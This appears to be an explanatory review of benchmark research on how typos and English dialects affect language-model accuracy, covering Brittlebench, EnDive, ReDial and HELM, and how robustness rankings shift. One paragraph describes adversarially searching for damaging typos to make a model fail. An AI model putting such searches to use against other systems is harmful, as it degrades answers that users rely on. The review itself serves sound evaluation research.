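The most complete collapse in Brittlebench is on HumanEval's programming problems. Under changes to the words, Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied errors from the prompt into their programs. For example, one wrote "numbe r" for a variable called "number", and a program with a stray space in a name doesn't run. Romanou and colleagues note that the programs still contained the intended logic. On GSM8K, the same kinds of change lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 14.9 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.2.

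These HumanEval scores shouldn't count as evidence that the models failed to understand the task, but they do point to a practical problem. A programmer who misspells a name in existing code may want the model to keep the misspelling so that the new code matches, or may want it corrected everywhere, and the test doesn't specify which.

### Combined changes and chosen typos

Most tests apply one kind of change at a time, but a hurried message may have typos, missing words and odd spacing all at once. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one model, Qwen3-8B, using MMLU. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and the worst lowered it by about 45%. Applying the same two changes in the reverse order could also give quite a different score.

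The 45% is the worst result among many pairs, and not all of Brittlebench's changes are typos. Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 16.5 points over the six benchmarks, nearly twice as much as typos did. So the figure shows that losses can build up, but it isn't an estimate of how two ordinary mistakes would affect accuracy on an ordinary question.

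Someone who wants a model to fail is more likely to succeed by searching for harmful typos than by adding random ones. If 5% of the possible typos in a question lead to a wrong answer, a person who tries 50 random typos one at a time has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan et al., 2024) studied attacks of this sort. According to Mibayashi and Ohshima's summary, a small number of typos substantially reduced performance on reasoning tasks. The models of that time are now old, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but the advantage of searching doesn't depend on the model.

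An attacker may not need to search for the most damaging typos. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems that contained an extra, irrelevant sentence and swapped letters in either the relevant text or an equally long stretch of the irrelevant text. The four open models lost 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant text and 2.5 points, which is small enough to be chance, when they were in the irrelevant text. Since the relevant text also contains the numbers, some of the 21 points may again come from typos that changed the problem. Still, the contrast explains why the same number of typos can make a model fail one question but not another.

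### When typos do nothing or raise the score

Many changes that look disruptive have little effect. When Zhu and colleagues added "um" or "you know" to prompts, the four open models they tested stayed within a point of their clean averages on both BoolQ and GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B lost at most 2 points when they replaced words with others that sound the same, as speech recognition software does, and at most 4 when they replaced characters with similar-looking ones, as scanning software does. In Japanese, replacing words with others pronounced the same lowered the average score only from 60.9% to 60.5%, even though some replacements changed the meaning entirely, such as "currently" becoming "original sin". Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually gave the model enough information to answer.

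Typos sometimes raise scores. Kodavali and Singh found that two versions of the small model Gemma-2-2B did better with typos than without them on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU with ten options per question. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, typos produced no clear trend. Models that are mostly guessing have little accuracy to lose, so their scores can easily rise by chance. Scores can also rise by chance when the sample is small. When GPT-4o had to answer maths problems without writing out its reasoning, it got 42 out of 100 right on the clean problems and 50 with keyboard noise.

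A rise in accuracy can also come from the way a test collects its answers. One of the Japanese models, a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with extra training, rose from 70.3% to 74.0% when letters and digits appeared in a wider form that Japanese keyboards can produce. Mibayashi and Ohshima cut off its replies after 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length may reach that limit before it answers, so anything that shortens its reasoning could raise its score. Nobody has checked whether that happened here, but a similar effect appeared in a test of Anthropic's models.

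The Haiku post added typos to BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. At the highest typo rate, which altered half the words in the post's sample text, the accuracy of Claude Opus fell by 9%, while that of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%. The post's first guess was that typos made Haiku try harder, much as a difficult font can make students remember a text better. But Haiku's replies became shorter as the typos increased, which didn't fit that guess. The rise appeared in both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not in small models from other companies or in Haiku's results on two other benchmarks.

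Haiku's accuracy rose with typos because of how the software graded its replies. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the software graded only the last one. With heavy typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the software more often graded the right code. The rise disappeared once every block was graded. Changes to the grading alone moved Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a bigger difference than typos at 10% severity made to any model's average in the studies above.

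## How much accuracy do models lose when a question is put in another dialect?

Most models lose between 0 and 12 percentage points of accuracy when the same questions are put in another dialect of English instead of Standard American English. Some tests show much larger losses on single tasks, but several of these losses probably come from how the test was run. The models in the main accuracy tests date from 2024 or earlier.

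### Predicting real tweets

HELM used tweets from the TwitterAAE dataset to test how well models predict text. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model needed 1.506 bits per byte for tweets aligned with White English and 2.114 for those aligned with African American English.

A byte is the storage that one ordinary letter or space takes up. Bits measure how unexpected the text was. If the model gave a probability of 1/2 to the token that came next, that token costs one bit, and if it gave 1/8, the token costs three. The score adds up these costs and divides by the length of the text:

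bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

B is the number of bytes, tᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the model gave that token after reading the earlier ones. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when one text splits into more tokens than another. OPT needed about 151 bits for a 100-byte tweet in the first group and 211 in the second, or 40% more.

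The gap is large, but it may partly reflect what the two groups tweet about, and it doesn't show that OPT would get more questions wrong. A reader may understand "Imma" at once even if they didn't expect the writer to choose it over "I'm going to".

### Multiple-choice questions altered by rules

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on the same questions in Standard American English and six other dialects. They used Multi-VALUE's grammar rules to convert the questions in BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (science exam questions), but left the answer options and supporting passages unchanged.

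Their main results cover only questions that a model had first answered correctly in Standard American English. On these, they describe drops of 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU for Singaporean and African American English. The largest drops in their detailed results are slightly higher, at 16.7 and 21.6. They also report results on all questions, which are far less dramatic:

| Model | Dialect | BoolQ, first correct | BoolQ, all | MMLU, first correct | MMLU, all |
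|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | African American | 14.1 | 3.5 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Singaporean | 16.7 | 4.8 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | African American | 8.1 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Singaporean | 11.8 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | African American | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Singaporean | 7.7 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The numbers are drops in percentage points, so −0.1 is a small gain. Pan and colleagues prefer the selected questions, which the model answers correctly in Standard American English, because getting them wrong in another dialect is a clear failure of service. That is a fair reason to look at these questions, but accuracy on them starts at 100%, so it can't rise when the dialect changes.

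Gemma-2B's results on MMLU show how misleading the selected set can be. The model scored 34.1% in both Standard American English and Singaporean English. When the questions were put in Singaporean English, it lost about a fifth of its correct answers but gained as many on questions it had got wrong in Standard American English. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of these changes were probably one guess replacing another.

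In another of their comparisons, GPT-4o-mini lost 1.1 points on the MMLU questions that the rules had changed into Chicano English, scoring 66.5% on the originals and 65.4% on the changed versions. Comparing the 65.4% with the model's 71.5% on the full set in Standard American English would overstate the loss as 6.1 points, because the rules could alter only 58% of the questions, and these were harder than the rest.

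Losses were smallest on SciQ, where no dialect lowered any of the three models' accuracy by more than 2.6 points. All three had scored above 94% on the original questions.

Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. One of the most harmful replaced "there" with "it" in sentences about what exists, which African American, Appalachian and Singaporean English allow. This rule lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where it applied. For example, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no when asked if there is a difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but answered yes when the question began "is it a difference between".

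### Questions rewritten by GPT-4o

EnDive, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues made by having GPT-4o rewrite questions in five dialects, covers harder tasks and stronger models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3 8B, both with and without an instruction to think step by step. With that instruction, GPT-4o lost accuracy in African American English on ten of the twelve tasks, and the median change over all twelve was a loss of about 4 points. Seven of the tasks show the range:

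| Task | Standard American | African American | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 91.75% | 88.33% | −3.4 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 90.15% | 85.64% | −4.5 |
| SVAMP, simpler maths problems | 94.59% | 92.74% | −1.9 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 93.19% | 90.29% | −2.9 |
| FOLIO, formal logic | 74.90% | 64.97% | −9.9 |
| WSC, what a pronoun refers to | 88.55% | 60.52% | −28.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 73.81% | 83.92% | +10.1 |

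The 28-point loss on WSC may reflect faulty rewrites rather than a failure to understand the dialect. Each question depends on one pronoun, and a rewrite that drops or replaces it can leave the question without a clear answer. Native speakers checked only a small sample of EnDive's rewrites, so they could easily have missed such errors.

The 10-point gain on programming is doubtful too. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o scored 85.00% in Standard American English and 84.56% in African American English. The instruction lowered the Standard American English score by 11 points and the African American English score by less than one. So the gain comes from an unusually low score on the original questions, and dialect seems to have made little difference to the model's programming.

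GPT-4o-mini also made gains on GSM8K. When told to think step by step, it scored 92.07% in Indian English and 89.58% in Standard American English, a gain of 2.5 points. Gupta and colleagues instead compare the 92.07% with 88.94%, a score without that instruction. In the other four dialects, the model's scores were within about a point of the matching scores in Standard American English.

Without the instruction to think step by step, the same model's score on GSM8K fell from about 89% in Standard American English to between 33% and 36% in each of the five dialects. A more likely cause than dialect alone is that the model worked through the original problems but answered the dialect versions immediately. The five dialects are very different but produced almost the same score, and adding the instruction removed the loss completely. Gupta and colleagues don't report checking this explanation.

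Small differences in EnDive are also hard to interpret because the scores in Standard American English and in other dialects don't always cover the same questions. Gupta and colleagues removed rewrites that were too similar to the originals, which left only 26 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in African American English. GPT-4o's score of 94.00% in Standard American English can't come from those 26 alone, because 24 correct answers would give 92.3% and 25 would give 96.2%. Some of the reported gains and losses may therefore reflect easier or harder questions rather than dialect.

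### Questions rewritten by speakers

The best evidence on African American English comes from ReDial, a benchmark presented in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,216 questions on programming, maths, logic and planning from seven existing tests. They hired 13 self-described proficient speakers of the dialect to rewrite the questions by hand, including some with a computer science background for the programming questions.

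The speakers had to make each question sound natural without changing its numbers, names, units or code. For example, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'". A second speaker checked whether each rewrite sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then flagged rewrites that might have changed the meaning, and people reviewed them.

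All 13 models in the study scored lower on the rewritten questions, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. These are some of the results without an instruction to think step by step:

| Model | Standard American | African American | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
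| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o's drop comes mostly from the 240 planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Each question lists the steps of a project and how long each step takes, then asks for the shortest possible time to finish when some steps can happen at once. On the other 976 questions, GPT-4o lost only about 3 points.

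Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on the African American English version of the planning task from 31.2% to 66.2%, and slightly lowered its score on the original version. The model could evidently solve many of these problems in the dialect, but the dialect wording seems to have made it less likely to work through them without being told to. Llama 3.1 70B shows the opposite effect on GSM8K, scoring 68.0% on the original questions and 92.0% on the African American English versions. When it was told to think step by step, the gain shrank to 6 points. There is no obvious reason for the dialect to make arithmetic easier, so the rewritten prompts probably led the model to show more of its working.

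These shifts are real losses for users. A person who gets a wrong plan because of how they phrased the question is no better off if the model could have solved it with another instruction. But a small change to the prompt could erase such a loss or turn it into a gain, so the loss is a poor guide to how well models understand the dialect.

Lin and colleagues' checks also missed at least one error. They describe GPT-4o failing on a problem about boxes of apple pie and blame its reasoning. But in the problem as they quote it, a man sold 4 fewer boxes on Saturday than on Sunday and also 15 more on Sunday than on Saturday, which can't both be true. GPT-4o's answer pointed out the contradiction. They treat the statement about 15 more boxes as the model's misreading, although it is in the rewritten question. One faulty question among 1,216 hardly matters, but if 1 in 50 rewrites had such a fault,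 the faults could account for much of a 3-point drop.

To compare dialect with typos, Lin and colleagues added misspellings and other errors to the original questions until the questions were harder for three models to predict than the dialect versions. The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium, still scored higher on the misspelled questions than on the dialect ones, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain their losses on dialect.

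### Models that "correct" the dialect

Research from 2026 on how models handle real African American English mostly doesn't measure whether they answer questions correctly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English, giving three versions with roughly the same content. Differences in topic therefore affect this comparison much less than they affect HELM's.

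In one test, the models read the start of a tweet and chose between two ways of continuing it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole test, most of the models chose the standard continuation more often even when the tweet began in African American English. Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time. But Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often.

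Dialect may not fully explain the preference. People wrote the African American English continuations on Twitter, while Gemini wrote the standard ones, and another model's tidy prose may be more predictable to models than a tweet. Comparing the standard continuations with Gemini's translations back into African American English would help separate the two explanations.

The models also labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To exclude changes caused by bad translation, the study looked only at tweets that got the same label in both African American English versions. Between 13% and 48% of these got a different label in Standard American English. There were no reference answers, so these rates measure inconsistency rather than lost accuracy.

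Dialect isn't the only reason the least consistent models changed their labels. Llama 3.1 70B gave all three versions the same label for only 27.8% of tweets. Together with the 48% figure, this implies that it changed its label for nearly half of the tweets even when both versions were in African American English. The same calculation for Gemma-3 gives about 3%, compared with 15% when the dialect changed. Gemma-3's results are therefore better evidence that dialect has an effect, although it was the most consistent of the six models overall.

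A model that prefers standard wording can still answer dialect questions correctly. If it reads "do" as "does" in "How many hearts do an octopus have?", it will still answer three. Silently correcting dialect does the most harm when a model edits or continues someone's writing, because it replaces the writer's own voice. In question answering, it should matter mainly when the dialect makes a distinction that the standard wording loses, as with the "be" that marks a habit.

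Models can often recognise such features. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to check 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews for five features of the dialect. With reasoning turned on, Gemini found almost every case. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of reports that were right, was 0.84 with a prompt written by the researchers and 0.91 with one Gemini wrote. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 0.62 with the researchers' prompt, mainly because it reported features that weren't there.

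When the same models wrote the next turn of the conversation, they rarely used the dialect. A separate classifier found at least one of the five features in 5.0% to 7.5% of their turns, compared with 14% of the turns people spoke. The human figure is rough because it comes from only 100 turns. Still, a model can evidently recognise the dialect while mostly replying in standard English.

*DialectLLM* (2026) found that 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to tell which variety of English a user was writing. It argues that a model that can't distinguish Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English can't reliably understand requests in them. This conclusion goes too far, because a person can understand a question without knowing where the writer comes from, and the same could be true of a model. Only a test with known answers can show whether a model misunderstood the request.

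### The worst case over several dialects

No study seems to have reported the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every one of several dialects. Pan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues score each dialect separately, and Lin and colleagues tested only one. HELM uses the lowest score for each question, but its fairness edits include only one dialect. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) examines the closely related question of whether models give stable and correct answers across dialect forms with the same meaning. *Trans-EnV* (2025) has especially suitable material for measuring this share, since it converts six benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 varieties typical of English learners.

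Pan and colleagues' results are detailed enough to calculate worst-case accuracy for the original and one dialect:

worst-case accuracy = standard accuracy × share of correct answers that stay correct

GPT-4o-mini answered 87.7% of BoolQ questions correctly in their original wording. When the questions were put in Singaporean English, 92.4% of those correct answers stayed correct, counting the few questions that the dialect rules left unchanged. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly in both versions, is therefore 81.0%, which is 6.7 points lower. Average accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, because the model also correctly answered some questions in Singaporean English that it had got wrong in the original.

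The published figures also give upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy across all six dialects. The model lost between 1.3% and 7.6% of its correct answers in each dialect, with the largest loss in Singaporean English. If every answer it lost in the other five dialects was also lost in Singaporean English, worst-case accuracy would be 81.0%. If no answer was lost in more than one dialect, the losses would add up to 27.9% of its correct answers, and worst-case accuracy would be 63.2%. The true figure is probably well above 63.2%, because the dialects share many features and some questions are easy to get wrong in any wording.

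Even an exact figure would include some accidental errors, and it wouldn't describe any single user's experience, since few people write in both Appalachian and Singaporean English. The score would be useful mainly to someone deciding whether speakers of all these dialects can rely on a model for the same questions.

### Does machine-made dialect overstate or understate the loss?

Lin and colleagues have the most direct evidence that machine-made dialect understates the loss in accuracy. They used Multi-VALUE's rules to add features of African American English to their original questions, applying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the possible changes. Accuracy generally fell as they added more features. But even with all the changes, four of the five models they tested this way lost less accuracy than they did on the speakers' rewrites. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model in the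 study.

Rules miss much of what the speakers changed. In one rewrite, "encode the final answer" became "wrap that answer up", a change in phrasing rather than grammar. Pan and colleagues cite these findings and suggest that the accuracy losses they measured may be underestimates too.

The speakers changed more than the dialect, however. The instructions let them add fillers, and one programming question gained remarks such as "feel me?" and an explanation of each example. At least one maths question gained a typo, "tehn" for "then". Some of the extra loss may come from typos and longer, chattier prompts. The speakers may also have used more dialect than they would in their own questions.

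Machine-made dialect can overstate the loss by using dialect features more often than real speakers do. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect lowered the performance of email agents, which search a mailbox and act on a user's request, on all three benchmarks. But it applied each dialect's features at the maximum density, which it calls a "deliberate worst case". Multi-VALUE's default settings also make uncommon features more frequent than in real use, so that they get tested.

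Dialect features are much less dense in real conversation. In De Timmerman and colleagues' interviews, 37 of the 100 five-turn excerpts contained none of the five features, even though the interviewers were African Americans who knew the speakers well. The habitual "be" appeared in only 14 of the 500 turns, and it was also rare in the interviews that Dunlap and McCoy studied.

Several dialect features together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Pan and colleagues tested three features of Singaporean English on 4,452 questions where all three could apply. The features lowered accuracy by 0.49, 0.34 and 0.38 points when applied separately, a total of 1.21, and by 2.00 points when applied together. A test that uses every possible feature may therefore exaggerate the loss for someone who uses only one or two.

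Both objections can be right, because rules add too much dialect grammar and leave out dialect speakers' ordinary phrasing. Lin and colleagues' comparison shows that rules understate the loss on their speakers' rewrites, but this may not hold for everyday questions, which may contain far less dialect than either the rewrites or the rule-converted questions. GPT-4o-mini's losses of 1 to 3 points on BoolQ and MMLU are probably too low for someone who writes the way ReDial's speakers did, but may be too high for someone who writes mostly standard English with an occasional dialect feature. A better estimate would need questions that dialect speakers typed for their own purposes, with checked answers and a faithful Standard American English version of each.

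## Is the most accurate model also the most robust?

Across a wide range of models, those that score highest on clean questions usually score highest on altered questions too. But they don't reliably lose less accuracy than other models, and models with similar scores often switch ranks when the wording changes.

### What "most robust" can mean

Someone who calls a model the most robust may mean that it has the highest worst-case accuracy, that it has the smallest drop, or that it keeps its place in the ranking. Two invented models show how these can conflict:

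| Model | Standard accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| B | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

Model A is more accurate than Model B on both the original wording and the worst-case wording, but its accuracy drops by almost four times as many points. A keeps 83% of its correct answers when the wording changes, compared with 94% for B.

Adding Model C, which scores 88% on the original questions and 80% in the worst case, moves Model A from first place to second under worst-case scoring. A's answers haven't changed, but its rank also depends on the other models in the comparison.

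A small drop in accuracy can even be a sign of weakness, because a model that gets few answers right has few to lose. In Ackerman and colleagues' comparison of seven models, Google's Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust overall, judged by the average size of the change in its scores in either direction. On PopQA's factual questions, it scored 13% on both the originals and the altered versions. Mixtral's scores changed the most, and its average fell from 39% to 36%, but it still answered almost three times as many altered questions correctly as Flan-T5-XXL.

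Google's Flan-UL2 was the most accurate model on BoolQ's yes/no questions, and its scores also changed the least. It scored 97% on the original questions and 95% on the altered versions. This kind of stability measure tends to favour models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their scores have little room to vary.

### Why the correlation in HELM is so strong

Liang and colleagues found a very strong Pearson correlation between standard and worst-case accuracy across HELM's 30 models in every scenario. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first for accuracy, robustness and fairness, and Anthropic's model was in the top three on each.

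Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because worst-case accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. The correlation would also be high if accuracy had nothing to do with the size of the drop, provided that the models differ much more in accuracy than in their drops. In that case, the correlation would be

r = s_A / √(s_A² + s_D²)

where s_A is the standard deviation of the models' standard accuracy (a measure of how widely the scores spread) and s_D is the standard deviation of their drops. HELM's models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters, and their accuracy varied widely. If s_A is 15 points and s_D is 3, the correlation is 0.98. Among models of similar ability, with an s_A of 3 points, it is 0.71. With an s_A of 1 point, it is only 0.32.

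Zhu and colleagues' results show the same effect in newer models. The table gives averages over their four benchmarks at 10% severity:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 14.6 |
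| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 11.2 |

Models that score higher on clean questions also tend to score higher on misspelled ones, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores. But clean accuracy is almost no help in predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. Its correlation with the drop is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

Standard and worst-case accuracy can be perfectly correlated even if the most accurate models lose the most points. If every model kept 90% of its correct answers in the worst case, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose 9 points, while one that started at 50% would lose 5.

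Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding depends partly on how they measured robustness and fairness. The link between accuracy and robustness agreed with earlier research on inputs not chosen to make models fail. The link between accuracy and fairness surprised them, because several earlier studies had found fairer models less accurate. They don't think their results contradict those studies, which measured fairness differently and didn't give models a few solved examples before testing them.

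When models all score high on a standard test, those scores may be a poor guide to robustness. Gupta and colleagues tested 19 older models trained to recognise duplicate questions. All scored above 89% on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on CheckList's simple tests of skills such as handling typos and negation, falling as low as 51%.

#### Is there a trade-off in theory?

Maloyan's review of robustness research describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A model that is less sensitive to changes in its input also picks up fewer of the fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy. According to the theoretical work he cites, no model can be perfectly robust to every permitted change and remain highly accurate.

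A model that ignored every one-letter difference would be robust to many typos, but it would treat "now" and "not" as the same word and get some questions wrong. A model can avoid this by using the rest of the sentence, which usually shows whether a letter is a typo. People understand most misspelled words and still tell "now" from "not", so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't prevent a model from being both accurate and robust to ordinary typos. The trade-off matters more when the permitted changes are large enough to make the question ambiguous.

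### Exceptions in HELM

HELM's clearest reversal is on HellaSwag. The worst-case scores here cover HELM's fairness edits:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 81.5% | 70.3% | 11.2 |
| Cohere xlarge | 81.1% | 66% | About 15 |
| TNLG v2 | 79.9% | 67.8% | 12.1 |

The most accurate model, text-davinci-002, stayed in first place after the fairness edits. Cohere's model was 1.2 points more accurate than TNLG v2 before the edits and almost 2 points less accurate after them. The edits cover more than dialect, so this reversal doesn't show that Cohere's model was worse at dialect.

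Small differences in the drop from standard to worst-case accuracy affect the ranking more when many models have nearly the same score. On the film reviews, nine models had a standard accuracy of about 95%. GPT-NeoX, a model from EleutherAI with 20 billion parameters, was the second most accurate at 94.8%. Its worst-case accuracy was only 3.6 points lower, at 91.2%, but that put it outside the top ten.

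The overall leader, text-davinci-002, also had some large drops. On RAFT, a set of 11 varied tasks in which models sort texts into categories, it fell from 66.7% to 40.0% under the fairness edits, although no other model lost much. GLM-130B, the most accurate model on RAFT at 85.8%, lost only about 3 points under the robustness edits, while the runner-up, AI21 Labs' J1-Grande, lost nearly 10. TNLG v2, another highly accurate model, had an even larger drop on NarrativeQA, though the cause is uncertain.

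The overall rankings changed less, though BLOOM ranked considerably higher for robustness and fairness than for accuracy. Meta's OPT ranked above GLM-130B for accuracy, but they roughly swapped places for robustness. HELM based these rankings on how often each model beat the others across the scenarios, so a model could move up by winning many comparisons narrowly, even if it lost a few by a wide margin.

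### How often do rankings change?

Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each task in Brittlebench before and after applying one kind of change. The ranking differed in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. This figure covers every kind of change they applied, including paraphrases and quotation marks around the prompt.

They also measured how much the order changed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

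ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. If two neighbours among six models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. If one model drops two places and the two below it each move up one, Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.83. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.82 with typos and 0.63 with blank lines around the prompt. With solved examples, it was 0.95 with typos. Typos therefore changed the order of the models on a single task moderately, and less than blank lines did.

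Averaging over the six multiple-choice benchmarks made the order of the models more stable. Without solved examples, typos did not change the average ranking of the six models. With solved examples, Qwen3-32B fell from first to fourth. Most of that fall probably came from a few benchmarks, since the order on individual tasks hardly changed.

Claude Opus 4.5, one of two commercial models in the same tests, averaged 78.6% on clean questions, behind Qwen3-32B's 81.5%. With typos, Opus led by 74.4% to 74.0%. With extra spaces, it fell to fourth of the eight models. But Opus's clean score was much higher in the analysis that excluded replies with no readable answer, so it may have been ahead of Qwen on clean questions too.

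In Zhu and colleagues' results, only one pair of models changes order when the text is noisy. GPT-5.4 with thinking scores 2.7 points above GPT-4o on clean text but 4 points below it on noisy text. GPT-4o's score drops the least, but standard GPT-5.4 still scores highest on noisy text. When the noise is swapped letters, standard GPT-5.4 scores highest and also drops the least.

Models with similar accuracy on clean questions can differ in how well they handle typos. GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B are less than a point apart on clean questions, but 6.6 points apart with keyboard noise and 11.6 with swapped letters. These gaps are approximate because the GPT models' samples were small.

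On French text, by contrast, the six models Yu and colleagues tested kept the same order throughout. No model's overall accuracy fell by more than 1.8 points, so the ranking was unlikely to change. It nearly did with the lighter set of alterations, when Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen3-14B by 78.07% to 78.01%, or two correct answers out of 3,360.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) examined how altering text affects models' predictions and internal processing. Changes in the probability that models assigned to the text did not support a single robustness ranking across model families either. The order of alterations by how much harm they did depended on the measure and was only partly consistent across models.

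### Are larger models more robust?

Larger models generally score higher on altered questions. Whether they also have smaller drops depends on the test. The table gives the drop for models in the same family, from smallest to largest:

| Test | Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, typos | Qwen3 | 4, 8, 32 | 9.3, 8.5, 7.5 |
| Romanou and colleagues, typos | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 9.3, 7.1 |
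| Yu and colleagues, French | Qwen3 | 8, 14, 32 | 1.8, 1.3, 0.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, French | Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 1.3, 1.2, 0.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, up to 12 languages | Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 2.4, 2.9, 2.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, up to 12 languages | OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 | 1.7, 2.5, 1.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, up to 12 languages | Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8 | 1.7, 4.0, 2.9 |

In the English and French tests, each increase in model size reduced the drop in performance. But in Zhao and colleagues' multilingual tests with MulTypo, the middle-sized model in every family lost the most points.

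Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust, because they use the relative drop in score. For Gemma, the relative drop falls from 9.9% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest, mainly because the largest starts from a much higher score. Qwen's smallest and largest models both lose 5.7%. Relative drops favour models with high scores, and drops in points favour models close to guessing, so neither measure is ideal here.

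Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest they tested, lost the most from typos on MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about stories, dropping 9.8%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, improved slightly, although such a small model may have been mostly guessing.

The tests suggest that larger models are modestly more robust within a family, but that size is a poor predictor of robustness across families. Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet typos lowered their accuracy by almost the same amount in Brittlebench. In the older tests by Gupta and colleagues, larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next larger one.

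Larger models may also be more robust in their accuracy but not in their confidence estimates. Yu and colleagues measured how well the probabilities models gave to possible answers matched the correct ones. Alterations made this match worse, and the effect wasn't consistently smaller in larger models. This matters when people use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

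### Does instruction tuning help?

HELM and MulTypo seem to disagree about whether instruction tuning makes models more robust. Text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model, two of HELM's leaders for robustness, were both instruction-tuned. In MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that it raised scores but didn't make the models more robust. In many cases the tuned model lost at least as many points as the original. On maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 when the text had 40 typos per 100 words.

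The findings are compatible because HELM ranks models by their worst-case score, while Zhao and colleagues measured how far the score drops. Instruction tuning can raise a model's clean score by 15 points and its score with typos by 10. Typos then lower the tuned model's score by 5 points more than before, but it is still the better choice for someone who makes typos.

Kodavali and Singh found that instruction-tuned models held up better on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions. But the researchers had changed what the instructions required, for example by asking for four answers instead of two. The result shows that tuned models cope better with new requirements, but it isn't evidence that they cope better with misspelled instructions.

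### When is a difference too small to trust?

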